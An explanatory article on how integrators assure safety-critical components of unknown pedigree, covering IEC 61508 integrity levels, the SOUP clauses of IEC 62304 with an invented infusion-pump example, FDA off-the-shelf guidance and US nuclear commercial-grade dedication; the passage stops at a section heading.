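# Assuring components whose design is unavailable: software of unknown pedigree, commercial-grade dedication and learned models

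## What is a component of unknown pedigree, and why is it hard to assure?

Many safety-critical products contain software that their makers did not write. An infusion pump may run on an operating system bought from another company, and a nuclear plant may measure pressure with a transmitter that its manufacturer also sells to breweries. The integrator is the organisation that builds such a component into its own product or plant. It is responsible for the safety of the result, but the supplier that developed the component holds whatever knowledge of its design exists.

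Safety engineers call a component like this software of unknown pedigree, or SOUP. The term covers software that was not written for the product that now uses it, and software without adequate records of how it was developed. Such software is not necessarily bad, but the integrator has less evidence than regulators normally expect, and several industries have special rules for accepting it.

### What counts as SOUP

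Many kinds of component can have an unknown pedigree. In *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome include graphics libraries that a programmer links into a larger program, compilers, stress-analysis packages, operating-system kernels, web servers and database engines. They also include complete units of hardware and software, such as programmable logic controllers, which are industrial computers that read sensors and switch machinery. A compiler doesn't run in the finished product, but a faulty one can introduce an error into it. Their worked example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises factories on handling explosive dusts. It depended on Microsoft Windows, a Prolog system, a C++ compiler and an automated testing tool, and the main evidence for these was a large user base and the supplier's track record.

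Commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) software is a closely related term. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised the UK's nuclear safety committee, uses it for software developed outside the process that the system's builders control. COTS software is not always SOUP, since a product on general sale may come with excellent records. SOUP also includes software that was never sold, such as a module that the integrator's own firm wrote twenty years ago for another machine and whose paperwork has since disappeared.

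US nuclear regulation has a broader category, the commercial-grade item, which covers valves and relays as well as software. A commercial-grade item affects a safety function but was not designed and made under a nuclear quality assurance programme. It must pass an acceptance process called dedication before a plant can rely on it.

The phrase "software with an uncertain pedigree" already appears in the 1998 study group's report. Most later discussion draws on two reports that the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published in 2001. HSE had commissioned them from the consultancy Adelard, where Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome worked, to learn how integrators could use existing software and still comply with IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. One report covers the evidence an integrator is likely to find, and the other covers how to build a safety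 argument from it. HSE offered both as an illustration of a principled approach, and noted that they gave the authors' opinions and not necessarily its policy. The wording has changed since then. Medical-device standards refer to unknown provenance, while IET's *Safety in the SOUP* (2007), a talk at an aviation seminar, uses "unknown pedigree".

### Why integrators use it anyway

Cost is the obvious reason to use such components, and Bishop and colleagues add that for some systems mass-market software may be the only way to finish in a practical amount of time.

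In the nuclear industry, the pressure also comes from having fewer products to choose from. The *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996), written by a working group of utilities and suppliers and published by the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), explains that plants had opened with analogue instruments that were becoming obsolete, and the readily available replacements were digital. Many suppliers had dropped their nuclear quality assurance programmes as the market contracted. The remaining special nuclear products tended to be expensive, because a handful of buyers bore the whole development cost, and few of these products had much operating history. *Software Certification in Nuclear I&C Components* (2022), from the Swedish energy research body Energiforsk, reports that a plant may find no instrument on the market without software.

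Wide use is also a safety argument for commercial components, because when a product has many thousands of users, its faults have had many chances to appear. Butler, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) count this among the advantages of such components in *COTS Digital Devices in Safety Critical Industries*. According to the foreword, nuclear-grade products are tested extensively but sell in small numbers, so problems that the tests did not foresee may survive longer. Bishop and colleagues support the argument with a formula for reliability growth, but the benefit depends on users reporting faults, the supplier fixing them, and the product otherwise staying the same.

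### Why software is not like a valve

A valve sticks because its seal has corroded or its spring has weakened. Engineers cannot predict when a particular valve will stick, but they can measure the rate of such failures across thousands of valves. These are called random failures, and the standard defence against them is redundancy. If two valves each fail to close once in 1,000 demands, and they fail independently, both will fail about once in a million demands.

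Software does not corrode or weaken. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a program fails only because of a design fault, which was either there from the beginning or introduced by a later change. Engineers call this systematic failure. Every copy of the program contains the same fault, so a second copy that receives the same input also fails. If two identical computers replaced the two valves, the chance of a software fault defeating both would still be one in 1,000. When a single cause disables several channels meant to back each other up, the result is a common-cause failure, which EPRI named the most notable concern about digital equipment in nuclear safety systems.

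The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in this way. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure the launcher's motion. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other was on standby. The design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, which builds up horizontal speed more slowly. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence on 4 June 1996, a value related to horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in the software, and the standby unit stopped working. The active unit failed for the same reason a twentieth of a second later. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) records that the launcher then veered off its path, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. This happened even though the software's pedigree was known. Its documentation existed, and the same unit was in service on Ariane 4.

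Hardware can also fail because of design faults. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of accidents in pipework and pressure vessels that traced 23% of them to such faults, and they warn that complex microchips fail in much the same way as software. Probabilities still apply to systematic failures, and Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, sets out to correct the misreading that they don't. A faulty program will, at least in principle, fail every time it meets the triggering input, but nobody knows when that input will next occur in operation. The program's failure in the plant is therefore as uncertain as a valve's, and it makes sense to ask how probable it is.

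### How reliable the component has to be

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each a band of required reliability for a safety function. For a function that acts only on demand, such as shutting down a reactor when the pressure gets too high, each band is a range for the average probability that the function fails when it is needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Roughly, one failure in |
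|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

DUST-EXPERT had to meet SIL 2, which meant a dangerous answer in no more than one consultation in 100. The computerised protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B had a target of 10⁻³ failures per demand, on the line between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Functions that work continuously are measured in failures per hour, and Littlewood gives 10⁻⁹ as the sort of figure required for aircraft flight control. A SIL applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to final valve, so a software component within it may account for only part of the allowed failures.

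It is not clear that ordinary industrial software reaches the higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Littlewood and colleagues reproduce data on control and protection software from the nuclear, chemical and aerospace industries, in which most systems fell below SIL 2 and many below SIL 1. The data may understate the software's safety, because not every failure would have been dangerous, or overstate it, because users probably reported only the large failures. Moving from SIL 1 or 2 to SIL 3 or 4 requires about a hundredfold improvement, and the study group doubted that it would be practicable to obtain evidence of this for off-the-shelf software.

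Software has still often performed well in service. The study group cites the US public telephone network, where a single switch could contain several million lines of code. Over two years, software errors caused 2% of customer downtime, less than any other cause except vandalism. Computers in the shutdown systems of Canadian CANDU reactors had run for 288 computer-years by 1991, and every computer failure had been in the safe direction. The group found it difficult and expensive to demonstrate such reliability before the software is in service, when a regulator has to decide.

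### Two sources of confidence

An integrator can gain confidence in a component by examining its design through source code, design documents and analysis of its internal workings (white-box evidence), or by observing its behaviour in tests and in the field (black-box evidence). The two kinds of evidence easily support each other for a valve, but each kind presents problems for software.

Testing provides weaker evidence for software because software is discontinuous. In Littlewood and colleagues' comparison, a bridge that carries 10 tonnes will very probably carry eight, so one test gives evidence about many untested loads. A program that handles one input correctly may fail on a neighbouring one, and there are usually far too many possible inputs to test them all. SOUP also often has functions that the integrator does not need. Bishop and colleagues point out that these can compromise the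 safety application, and a tester who does not know about a function is unlikely to test it.

In a white-box assessment of a mechanical part, engineers list the few ways it can fail and trace the effects of each, a method called failure modes and effects analysis. Energiforsk notes that this method cannot be applied to software, so assessors look harder at the development process instead. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter on safety-related software, gives a further reason for looking at process. Statistical methods cannot come close to confirming the levels of software risk that safety demands, so standards mostly regulate how developers work and, to a lesser extent, the properties of what they produce. This is a problem for SOUP because its developers either followed some other process or followed a good one and cannot prove it, and the integrator cannot go back and redevelop the component.

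Black-box evidence can be stronger than evidence that depends on seeing inside a component. The 1998 study group preferred direct evidence to indirect, so measured reliability in operational testing, for example, may carry more weight than evidence of thorough test coverage. But the group also preferred deterministic evidence to statistical, and proving that some class of failure cannot occur generally requires examining the component's internals. The two preferences conflicted at Sizewell B. The safety assessors, including the regulator, accepted the target of 10⁻³ on the basis of the development process, analysis of the product and dynamic testing. Others argued that statistically representative tests would have justified the same figure with greater confidence. The study group found no objective principle for deciding whether that extra confidence was necessary.

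British nuclear practice now combines elements of both. Butler and colleagues describe a justification with two legs, one that assesses the quality of the supplier's development process and another that examines the device independently of the supplier. For the highest safety class, the second leg must include independent review or analysis of the source code, so an integrator who cannot obtain the code cannot complete that leg.

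### Withheld, lost or never made

When a component's design is unavailable, an integrator who requests documents receives nothing useful. This looks much the same whatever the reason, but different reasons call for different remedies.

Sometimes the supplier has the design but withholds it, perhaps to protect trade secrets or because the customer is too small to matter. EPRI observed that nuclear power is a minor part of most commercial suppliers' markets and that plants should expect little extra effort from them. In these cases the evidence exists, and the customer may be able to get it through a contract, a confidentiality agreement or an inspection at the supplier's premises.

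In other cases the design records have been lost, perhaps because the supplier closed or the engineers retired. The integrator must then recreate the missing specification and design documents, which Littlewood and colleagues thought could be very difficult. If the source code survives, analysing it can recover a good deal of the missing information. *Integrity Static Analysis of COTS/SOUP* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2003) describes how the code of an off-the-shelf product was examined, without running it, to help justify using the product in a safety-related system. Related work on reverse engineering found that conclusions drawn from the architecture and design documents alone would have been misleading, so the code may be more useful than the documents.

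The kind of design that the assessment needs may also never have existed. EPRI noted that commercial software often evolved with little planning or documentation, and even a cooperative supplier cannot provide a hazard analysis that nobody carried out. For a conventional program, an analyst can recover some of the missing information. Programmers chose the program's instructions for reasons, and a patient analyst can work out many of them by reading the code.

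A learned model is a component whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The kind of design needed to assure it may therefore not exist, even in the supplier's own files.

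## How do medical-device rules accept software of unknown provenance?

IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical-device software, sets out how to develop and maintain the software but doesn't set a minimum level of reliability. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the consolidated text, defines compliance as carrying out the listed processes, activities and tasks. An assessor checks this by inspecting documents and reviewing how the work was done. An integrator who wants to use software of unknown provenance (SOUP) therefore has to document what the device needs from the component, how the component could contribute to an injury, and which version is in the product.

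IEC 62304 requires software risk management to take place within the wider process of ISO 14971, the general standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Under ISO 14971, the integrator looks for ways the device could cause harm, estimates how severe and how probable each harm is, and adds controls until the remaining risk is acceptable. The integrator therefore accepts a SOUP component only for a particular use in a particular device.

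The standard's legal force varies by jurisdiction. The American edition, AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), is voluntary unless a government authority adopts it. In Japan conformity is compulsory, according to guidance for developers from AMED, the country's medical research agency. In Europe, Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices, issued *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013) to explain how the standard related to the device directive then in force.

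The clause numbers and safety classes below come from edition 1.1, which combines the original 2006 text with Amendment 1 of 2015. When IEC published the amendment, it announced that work on a second edition was continuing. That edition may have appeared by late 2026, but this is unconfirmed. An integrator preparing a new file should check IEC's catalogue first, because a second edition could renumber the clauses or change the classes.

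### The two-part definition

Under clause 3.29, software is SOUP if it is already developed and generally available, and was not written for inclusion in the medical device. Software from an earlier project is also SOUP if adequate records of its development process are unavailable.

Under the first part of the definition, an operating system that its supplier wrote for general sale is SOUP even if it has a full set of certification documents. An old in-house module is SOUP only if its records are inadequate.

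The definition does not distinguish between withheld, lost and non-existent records, and the integrator's duties are the same in each case.

IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) narrowed the definition of SOUP. The second part now refers to a software item, an identifiable part of a program, instead of "software previously developed". Under a new note, a medical device's whole software system cannot count as SOUP. Without this rule, a firm with poor records could have called its entire product SOUP and avoided most of the standard.

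The amendment created a separate category, legacy software, for complete products that were legally marketed and are still sold, but lack enough objective evidence that their makers followed the current standard. Clause 4.4 gives these makers another route, which includes reviewing reports from the field, comparing existing documents with those the standard requires, and justifying continued use.

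The definition is also narrower than the one Bishop and colleagues used, because compilers fall outside the SOUP clauses. *Study on safety of medical devices software* (2016), which the engineering firm Serma Ingénierie carried out for ANSM, the French medicines and health products agency, found that the 2006 edition had no requirement to qualify development tools. The railway, automotive and nuclear standards that Serma compared it with all had one.

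### Safety classes A, B and C

The work a SOUP component requires depends on the safety class of the software it belongs to. The integrator classifies the whole software system by the harm it could contribute to. Amendment 1 changed the basis for this classification.

| Class | 2006 edition | Since Amendment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury or damage to health is possible | The software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or controls outside the software make the risk acceptable |
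| B | Non-serious injury is possible | The risk is still unacceptable with those outside controls, and the worst harm is a non-serious injury |
| C | Death or serious injury is possible | The risk is still unacceptable with those outside controls, and the worst harm is death or serious injury |

The 2006 edition based the initial class on the severity of possible harm. Software whose failure could kill was class C, although a hardware control that made the risk acceptable could lower it by one class. Since 2015, the integrator has considered external controls from the start. These can be hardware, an independent software system or a clinical procedure. If they make the risk acceptable, the software is class A, even if a failure without them could be fatal.

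Suppose the software in a heating pad for newborn babies could overheat the pad and cause fatal burns, but a separate thermal switch cuts the power at a safe temperature. Under the 2006 rules, the switch could lower the software from class C to class B, whereas under the amended rules the software can be class A if the switch makes the risk acceptable.

The integrator cannot justify a lower class by arguing that the software rarely fails. For classification, the standard sets the probability of a software failure at 1, so only controls outside the software can lower the class. This avoids the difficulty Littlewood and colleagues described of demonstrating a low failure rate before software is in service, and it also lets an integrator classify the software without any evidence of its reliability.

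Each part of the software inherits the safety class of the whole unless the integrator justifies a different one by explaining how segregation keeps that part from interfering with the others. Until the integrator assigns a class, the requirements for class C apply.

### The SOUP duties, clause by clause

The duties that concern SOUP are spread through the standard. ANSM's study found them in more than 12 chapters of the 2006 edition and recommended collecting them in one place.

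| Clause | What the integrator must do | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1 | Plan configuration and change management, including for SOUP | A, B, C |
| 5.1.5 | Plan how to integrate the software items, including SOUP, and test them during integration | B, C |
| 5.1.7 | Plan risk management, including the risks from SOUP | A, B, C |
| 5.3.3 | Specify the functional and performance requirements for the SOUP item | B, C |
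| 5.3.4 | Specify the hardware and software that the SOUP item needs | B, C |
| 5.3.5 | Identify any segregation that risk control depends on, and state how to ensure that it works | C |
| 5.3.6 | Verify that the architecture supports the proper operation of SOUP items | B, C |
| 6.1 | Plan how to evaluate and apply upgrades, bug fixes and patches, and how to deal with obsolescence | A, B, C |
| 7.1.2 | Consider SOUP failure or unexpected results as a cause of hazardous situations | B, C |
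| 7.1.3 | Evaluate the supplier's published list of anomalies, where SOUP failure could contribute to a hazard | B, C |
| 7.4.1 | Analyse changes, including changes to SOUP, for new causes of hazards | A, B, C |
| 8.1.2 | Record the title, the manufacturer and a unique designator such as a version number | A, B, C |

Planning comes first because the integrator must decide how to control the component before building anything around it. Some of the planning duties apply even to class A software, although a class A team does not have to plan integration testing.

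Under clause 5.3.3, the integrator writes the requirements for the component. A general-purpose component may have hundreds of functions, but the integrator specifies only what the device needs from it. Testers can then check the component against these requirements, even if the supplier never published a specification. Clause 5.3.4 covers what the component needs from the device, such as a processor type or an amount of memory. A sound component can fail on the wrong processor or with too little memory.

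Segregation is the only duty in the table that applies to class C alone. One way to segregate two software items is to run them on separate processors that share no resources, so that a crash in one cannot corrupt the other. The duty applies to any software item, and SOUP is an obvious candidate for segregation because the integrator knows least about how it might fail.

The risk clauses then require the integrator to assume that the component may fail and to trace what would happen. They also cover "unexpected results", because a component can work as its supplier intended and still return something the integrator did not expect, such as a temperature in Fahrenheit. If such a result could contribute to a hazardous situation, the integrator must at least evaluate any list of known anomalies that the supplier has published for the version in use, and decide whether each anomaly could start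 a sequence of events that leads to a hazardous situation.

If the supplier publishes no anomaly list, the integrator has nothing to evaluate under clause 7.1.3. Even a published list does not include faults that nobody has found.

The simplest duty, identification, applies to every class under clause 8.1.2. It also covers standard libraries, which developers easily overlook. The designator must be unique because evidence about one version may not hold for the next.

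An integrator working in class C must also produce a detailed design for each unit of code it writes itself and verify the unit against that design. It usually cannot do either for a component it receives as a finished product. The SOUP clauses in effect replace this work.

### A worked example: the database in an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse sets. Suppose its designers buy a small database engine to run inside it. The database holds a log of every infusion and the drug library, which lists the highest permitted dose of each drug. When the nurse enters a rate, the pump's dose calculator looks up the limit and rejects anything above it.

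The pump also has a second processor, which controls the motor and enforces a maximum flow. This external control does not remove the danger, because the processor has no information about which drug is in the bag, and a flow that is harmless with saline can kill a patient who is receiving a strong opioid. The software that includes the database therefore stays in class C.

The product, supplier and figures in the following record are invented.

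| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planning (5.1.1, 5.1.5, 5.1.7) | The database is under version control. The team tests it with the dose calculator before adding other software, and the risk plan covers database failures. |
| Function (5.3.3) | Returns the complete record for the selected drug, or an error. Keeps all saved records through a power loss. |
| Performance (5.3.3) | Answers within 50 milliseconds with 5,000 drugs in the library and 100,000 events in the log. |
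| Needs (5.3.4) | A 32-bit processor, 8 megabytes of memory, version 6.1 of the pump's operating system, and storage that writes data in the order it arrives. |
| Segregation (5.3.5) | The database runs on the display processor. The motor processor shares no memory with it and accepts only a flow rate, which it checks against the maximum. |
| Architecture review (5.3.6) | Reviewers confirm that the display processor can supply the listed memory and storage while all its other software is running. |
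| Contribution to hazards (7.1.2) | Wrong record, outdated record, no answer, or damaged log. |
| Known anomalies (7.1.3) | The supplier lists 14 for this version. Two need a detailed assessment. |
| Maintenance and changes (6.1, 7.4.1) | An engineer reads the supplier's release notes every month. The team repeats the risk analysis before adopting a new version. |
| Identification (8.1.2) | SampleStore, Example Data Ltd, version 4.2.1, patch 3. |

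ANSM's study, which analysed a sample of 156 incidents with medical software, helps with the functional requirements. It recommended using a recognised database system and stating, in any specification that involves a database, how the data will persist and remain intact, unique and confidential.

The entry on hazards needs the most work. If the database returns the record for the wrong drug, the dose calculator may accept ten times the safe dose. If an update fails halfway, the calculator may use a limit that the hospital has since lowered. If the database stops responding, it could freeze the screen and delay an alarm. A damaged log could lead a nurse to give a dose twice.

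The designers can control some of these failures outside the database. Each record can include the drug's code, which the calculator compares with the drug the nurse selected. A checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents, can reveal damage. A timer can raise an alarm if the database takes too long to respond. The designers specify these controls as requirements for the pump's own software and then test them.

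The first anomaly the team assesses is that a power failure during an update can leave the index pointing to the wrong record. This could lead directly to an overdose, so the team has the pump rebuild the index each time it starts and confirms by testing that the drug-code check catches any remaining error. The second anomaly is that the database sorts accented letters incorrectly. The team records that the pump sorts its drug menu with its own code, so the fault doesn't affect what the nurse sees.

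### No evidence about the supplier

The pump's record could satisfy the SOUP clauses without describing how Example Data Ltd develops its software. The integrator does not have to find out whether the supplier reviews its code, what it tests or how it decides a version is ready for release. The standard does not require the source code, a minimum period of field use or an estimate of the failure rate.

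This follows from the definition, whose second part covers software that lacks adequate development records. Requiring those records would exclude most of the software that the clauses are meant to admit. The approach is more permissive than British nuclear practice, which includes source-code review for the highest safety class.

ANSM's study objected to this part of the standard. It called the concept of SOUP simplistic and said that SOUP "does not provide any guarantee", because the component was not developed for the device or under the applicable standard, and its records are insufficient or missing. The study preferred the railway standard EN 50128, which has a dedicated clause restricting how developers may use "pre-existing software". However, it rated the proposed change as minor, intended mainly to make the requirements clearer and easier to apply.

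### What the FDA expects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further for higher-risk devices. Its guidance *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), first issued in 1999, describes what a company should submit when it seeks permission to sell a device containing off-the-shelf software. The guidance is not legally binding, and companies may satisfy the underlying regulations in other ways.

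The guidance covers generally available components for which the device maker "cannot claim complete software life cycle control", which roughly matches the first part of the IEC definition. It does not explicitly cover the second part, so an in-house module that was never sold and has missing records would not clearly qualify.

Much of the recommended documentation resembles a SOUP file. The FDA asks for the component's title, maker and version, the hardware and software it runs on, its function in the device, and a plan for controlling it. It also asks for a risk assessment, test plans and results, and a current list of defects. When a company changes a component, the FDA recommends checking the literature and other users' experience on the internet as well as the supplier's reports.

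In its guidance, the FDA accepts that black-box testing may support some claims about a component. But it warns that a new component brings unknown logic paths into the product, so it recommends retesting the full system to check that nothing elsewhere has broken.

A company's remaining obligations depend on whether the device's documentation level is Basic or Enhanced. Enhanced applies when a software failure or flaw could present a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. Software that examines images for retinal disease is one of the FDA's examples, because a false result could seriously harm the patient. An aid for assessing mild concussion from eye movements needs only Basic documentation, partly because doctors would not rely on it alone for a diagnosis.

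At the Enhanced level, the company should also give assurance that the supplier's development methods are appropriate and sufficient for the intended use, for example through a thorough review of the supplier's design, development and qualification documents. The 2023 text does not specifically require an on-site audit. The company should also show how it would keep the component working and supported if the supplier changed it or stopped supporting it. At the Basic level, the company keeps this information in its own files, and the FDA may request more.

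In June 2023, the FDA's new general guidance on device software replaced three "levels of concern" (Minor, Moderate and Major) with these levels, according to Exponent's *Food and Drug Administration announces revised documentation requirements for medical device software* (2023). The FDA revised the off-the-shelf guidance in August to match.

The FDA's levels do not correspond exactly to the IEC classes. A company determines the FDA level before it applies any risk controls, whereas the IEC class depends partly on controls outside the software. The heating pad could therefore have class A software under IEC 62304 and still need Enhanced documentation in the United States. The FDA level also applies to the whole device, while IEC 62304 allows segregated parts of the software to have different classes. The infusion pump would probably need Enhanced documentation, so its maker would have to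 find out how Example Data Ltd works.

A supplier may refuse to share that information with a customer. It can instead send confidential details of its development and testing directly to the FDA in a master file. The FDA can then examine evidence that the integrator has never seen. This does not help if the records were lost or never existed, or if the supplier is unwilling to submit them.

### What a complete file leaves open

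The pump's designers could complete every entry in their SOUP record whether the database was excellent or poor, and the two records might look much the same. The list of anomalies could even make the better database look worse, because a careful supplier may publish a longer list than a careless one. The record contains no estimate of how often the database will return a wrong answer.

A defender of IEC 62304 can reply that the record does not need to, because the integrator has already assumed that the software will fail. Protection must therefore come from the rest of the device, where the integrator designs and checks it under ISO 14971. This is a good reply for some failures. If the dose calculator always detects a mismatched drug code, the patient's dose will be much the same whether the database returns the wrong drug's record once a year or once a day.

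The reply is weaker when the control is imperfect. Suppose the database returns an outdated limit in one infusion in 10,000, and the nurse notices 99 times out of 100. One infusion in a million would then go ahead with the wrong limit. If the database failed 100 times as often, the figure would be one in 10,000, but the SOUP record would be the same. If the integrator sets the database's probability of failure at 1, the figure is one in 100, which is hardly acceptable. The integrator must then find a better control or rely on the database's reliability, which the SOUP clauses do not measure.

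A further problem is that stopping an infusion pump is not always safe. A reactor protection system can usually respond to a fault by shutting the reactor down, but a pump that stops whenever its database fails may interrupt a drug that is maintaining a patient's blood pressure. Designers can let the pump continue at its last setting, but it would then run without a working limit check. Either way, frequent failures would put patients at risk even if the pump detected every one.

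The FDA guidance similarly allows risk controls to make up for missing evidence about the supplier. It says a component may be unsuitable if the company cannot give assurance about the supplier's methods and the remaining risk is also unacceptable. A company with strong controls may therefore still be able to use a component whose supplier discloses nothing. For the pump, this would require a control against outdated dose limits that does not depend on the database, such as a separate check that the library's version matches the hospital's current one.

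## How does nuclear dedication turn a commercial product into a safety component?

IEC 62304 lets a manufacturer use a component without finding out how its supplier works. US nuclear regulation is stricter, and a plant that uses a commercial product in a safety system needs evidence that the product deserves as much confidence as one made specially for nuclear service. Dedication is the process of gathering and judging that evidence.

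The utility that runs the plant can dedicate a product itself or have the manufacturer or a specialist firm do it. Whoever does the work is called the dedicator and takes on legal duties that a commercial supplier doesn't normally have.

### The legal test

Part 21 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 21) defines dedication, and EPRI's 1996 guideline TR-106439 uses the wording in force in 1995. Dedication must provide "reasonable assurance" that a commercial-grade item will perform its intended safety function. In this respect, under the rule, the item counts as equivalent to one designed and manufactured under a quality assurance programme that meets Appendix B of 10 CFR Part 50.

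Appendix B sets the minimum requirements for such a programme. The Atomic Energy Commission added the appendix in 1970, after incidents and near misses had shown the need for formal checks on design, manufacture and construction. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives this history in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule it proposed in July 2026.

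Unlike a nuclear-grade supplier, a commercial supplier does not design and make its product under an Appendix B programme. The legal test therefore compares how much confidence the buyer can have in each supplier's product, rather than how the suppliers developed them.

The words "in this respect" also limit the comparison to the safety function. The safety functions are keeping the reactor's coolant inside its pressure boundary, shutting the reactor down and keeping it shut down, and preventing or limiting accidents that could expose people outside the site to radiation. A part that doesn't affect these functions, such as a decorative cover, needs no dedication.

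EPRI illustrated the test with two bars of equal height. The supplier's work under an approved programme fills much of the nuclear-grade bar. The supplier's share of the commercial bar is smaller, so the dedicator has to make up the difference with reviews, analyses and tests. Operating experience can also contribute more to the commercial bar.

The bars have no scale, and EPRI chose the proportions somewhat arbitrarily. "Reasonable assurance" is an engineering judgement, not a probability of failure like those that define the SILs. The dedicator has to record the basis for the judgement in enough detail for a comparably qualified person to reach the same conclusion. Two careful dedicators could still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

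Dedication is itself safety-related work, so the dedicator needs its own Appendix B programme. The dedicator must keep records that an auditor can follow, evaluate departures from the requirements and report defects. A utility that hires another firm to dedicate a product typically audits that firm first.

### From plant requirements to critical characteristics

The usual procedure comes from NP-5652, an earlier EPRI guideline that developed from the industry's work on commercial parts in the late 1980s. It worked well for mechanical and electrical equipment. The 1996 guideline kept the sequence and explained how to apply it to products that contain software.

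The dedicator begins with a technical evaluation, which establishes what the item has to do in the plant and under what conditions. If the item replaces an older one, the evaluation also determines whether the two are equivalent. Replacing an analogue instrument with a digital one usually counts as a change to the plant's design. EPRI stressed that the requirements must be complete, because poorly defined requirements had caused many problems with digital equipment.

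Engineers carry out a failure analysis alongside this work. They identify how the larger system could fail, trace the possible causes to individual devices and assess how likely and serious each failure would be. A meter, for example, can read too high, read too low, freeze or go blank, and engineers can work out how each of these would affect the plant without knowing what fault inside the meter caused it. They therefore do not need a complete list of software faults, which nobody could compile.

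The dedicator uses the requirements and the failure analysis to select the critical characteristics, which are the properties that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that the item will perform its safety function. Each needs an acceptance criterion and a method of verification. For a meter, one critical characteristic might be accuracy. The criterion would be the largest error the plant's specification allows, and the method would be a bench test when the meter arrives.

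The dedicator has to verify every characteristic on the list, so the list should leave out features that are merely desirable. The list must include every characteristic the safety function needs, because an omitted one may go unchecked.

The list of critical characteristics often changes as engineers learn more about the product. EPRI gave the example of a watchdog timer, which the software must keep resetting. If the software stops, the timer runs out and triggers an action such as opening a relay. The engineers might discover that the supplier offers an optional connection from this timer to an external alarm. If the plant needs the alarm to protect against a frozen device, the connection becomes a critical characteristic. The engineers might instead add a separate watchdog outside the product, and some of the requirements would then apply to that watchdog.

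### The four ways to verify a characteristic

NP-5652 gives the dedicator four methods, and each has a weakness when the product contains software.

| Method | What the dedicator does | Main weakness for software |
|---|---|---|
| Special tests and inspections | Examines and tests the item, usually after delivery | Tests alone usually cannot establish built-in quality |
| Commercial-grade survey | Examines the supplier's practices and, for digital products, the design | The supplier has to cooperate |
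| Source verification | Observes or inspects work at the supplier while it is under way | The supplier has usually finished the software already |
| Performance record | Reviews how the item and its supplier have performed | The experience may come from different versions, settings or uses |

A dedicator can combine the methods, using different ones for different characteristics. Source verification is still useful for digital products, because an inspector can observe the manufacture of the hardware or check a software change that the supplier makes for a particular order. But it cannot show how the supplier developed a program that was complete before the order arrived.

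EPRI concluded that no single method would be enough for digital equipment, and that many devices would need tests, a survey and a performance record. The weaknesses in the table explain why. A test shows what one version did in conditions the tester chose. A performance record covers conditions the tester might not have thought of, but only if users reported their problems. A survey can reveal how the supplier handles those reports and whether the version on sale is the one the record covers.

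### What EPRI added for digital equipment

The 1996 guideline sorted critical characteristics into physical, performance and dependability categories. The categories are useful because each tends to need different evidence, but they have no formal significance, and the dedicator must verify every characteristic in all three.

Physical characteristics include dimensions, mountings and electrical connections. For a digital product, they also include the revision number of its software or firmware. Two units can look identical but contain different programs, so an inspector who checks only the model number could accept the wrong one.

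Performance characteristics cover what the item must do, how quickly and accurately it must do it, and the conditions, such as temperature, in which it must work. EPRI also included "must-not-do" functions and the item's behaviour when something goes wrong in this category. For instance, the specification might state which position an output must take when the power fails.

The must-not-do functions cover the unneeded features that Bishop and colleagues warned about. For example, an operator could put a controller into an unused mode by pressing the wrong key. EPRI therefore asked dedicators to write requirements for unused, unintended and prohibited functions as well as wanted ones. In its clauses on SOUP requirements, IEC 62304 does not require a list of what the item must never do.

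Digital equipment differs most from a valve or a relay in its dependability characteristics, which include reliability, built-in quality, and the supplier's version control and problem-reporting procedures. Inspection and testing alone usually cannot verify these characteristics, because they depend heavily on how the supplier developed the product. Some also depend on design features, such as a second processor that takes over when the first one fails.

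Dedicators had previously treated built-in quality as part of the supplier's quality programme. EPRI listed it as a critical characteristic so that dedicators would examine it and record the result, and acknowledged that this might look like a departure from normal practice. As a critical characteristic, built-in quality needs an acceptance criterion and evidence, although the criterion is less precise than a length or a voltage. A product whose development lacked some of the steps or documents of modern software engineering can still pass if the other evidence is good enough.

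### Dedication cannot improve a product

A utility may spend months testing a controller and reviewing its design, but this work does not change the controller the supplier shipped. According to EPRI, the dedicator's work helps confirm that the product already has adequate quality but does not add any. EPRI also says that if a product has a critical shortcoming, dedication may be impossible at any cost.

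The plant can still make a product safer to use, for instance by adding an alarm that sounds when the product fails. This changes the system around the product and may reduce what the plant requires of the product itself.

The cost of dedication depends on how serious a failure would be, how rigorous the supplier's practices are, and how mature and complex the product is. A more expensive product may therefore cost less overall if its supplier's better records reduce the dedicator's work. EPRI suggested screening suppliers before committing to a survey, by asking whether they would allow one and whether they would report problems later.

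The cost of filling a gap in the evidence also depends on why the gap exists. A supplier that withholds its design may open its files if the utility pays for the supplier's time. If the supplier never analysed how the product could fail, the dedicator may have to do the analysis itself.

EPRI's guideline includes worked examples that show how the effort grows. These are illustrations, not case histories, and EPRI deliberately chose ones in which dedication succeeds.

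### A meter accepted without a visit

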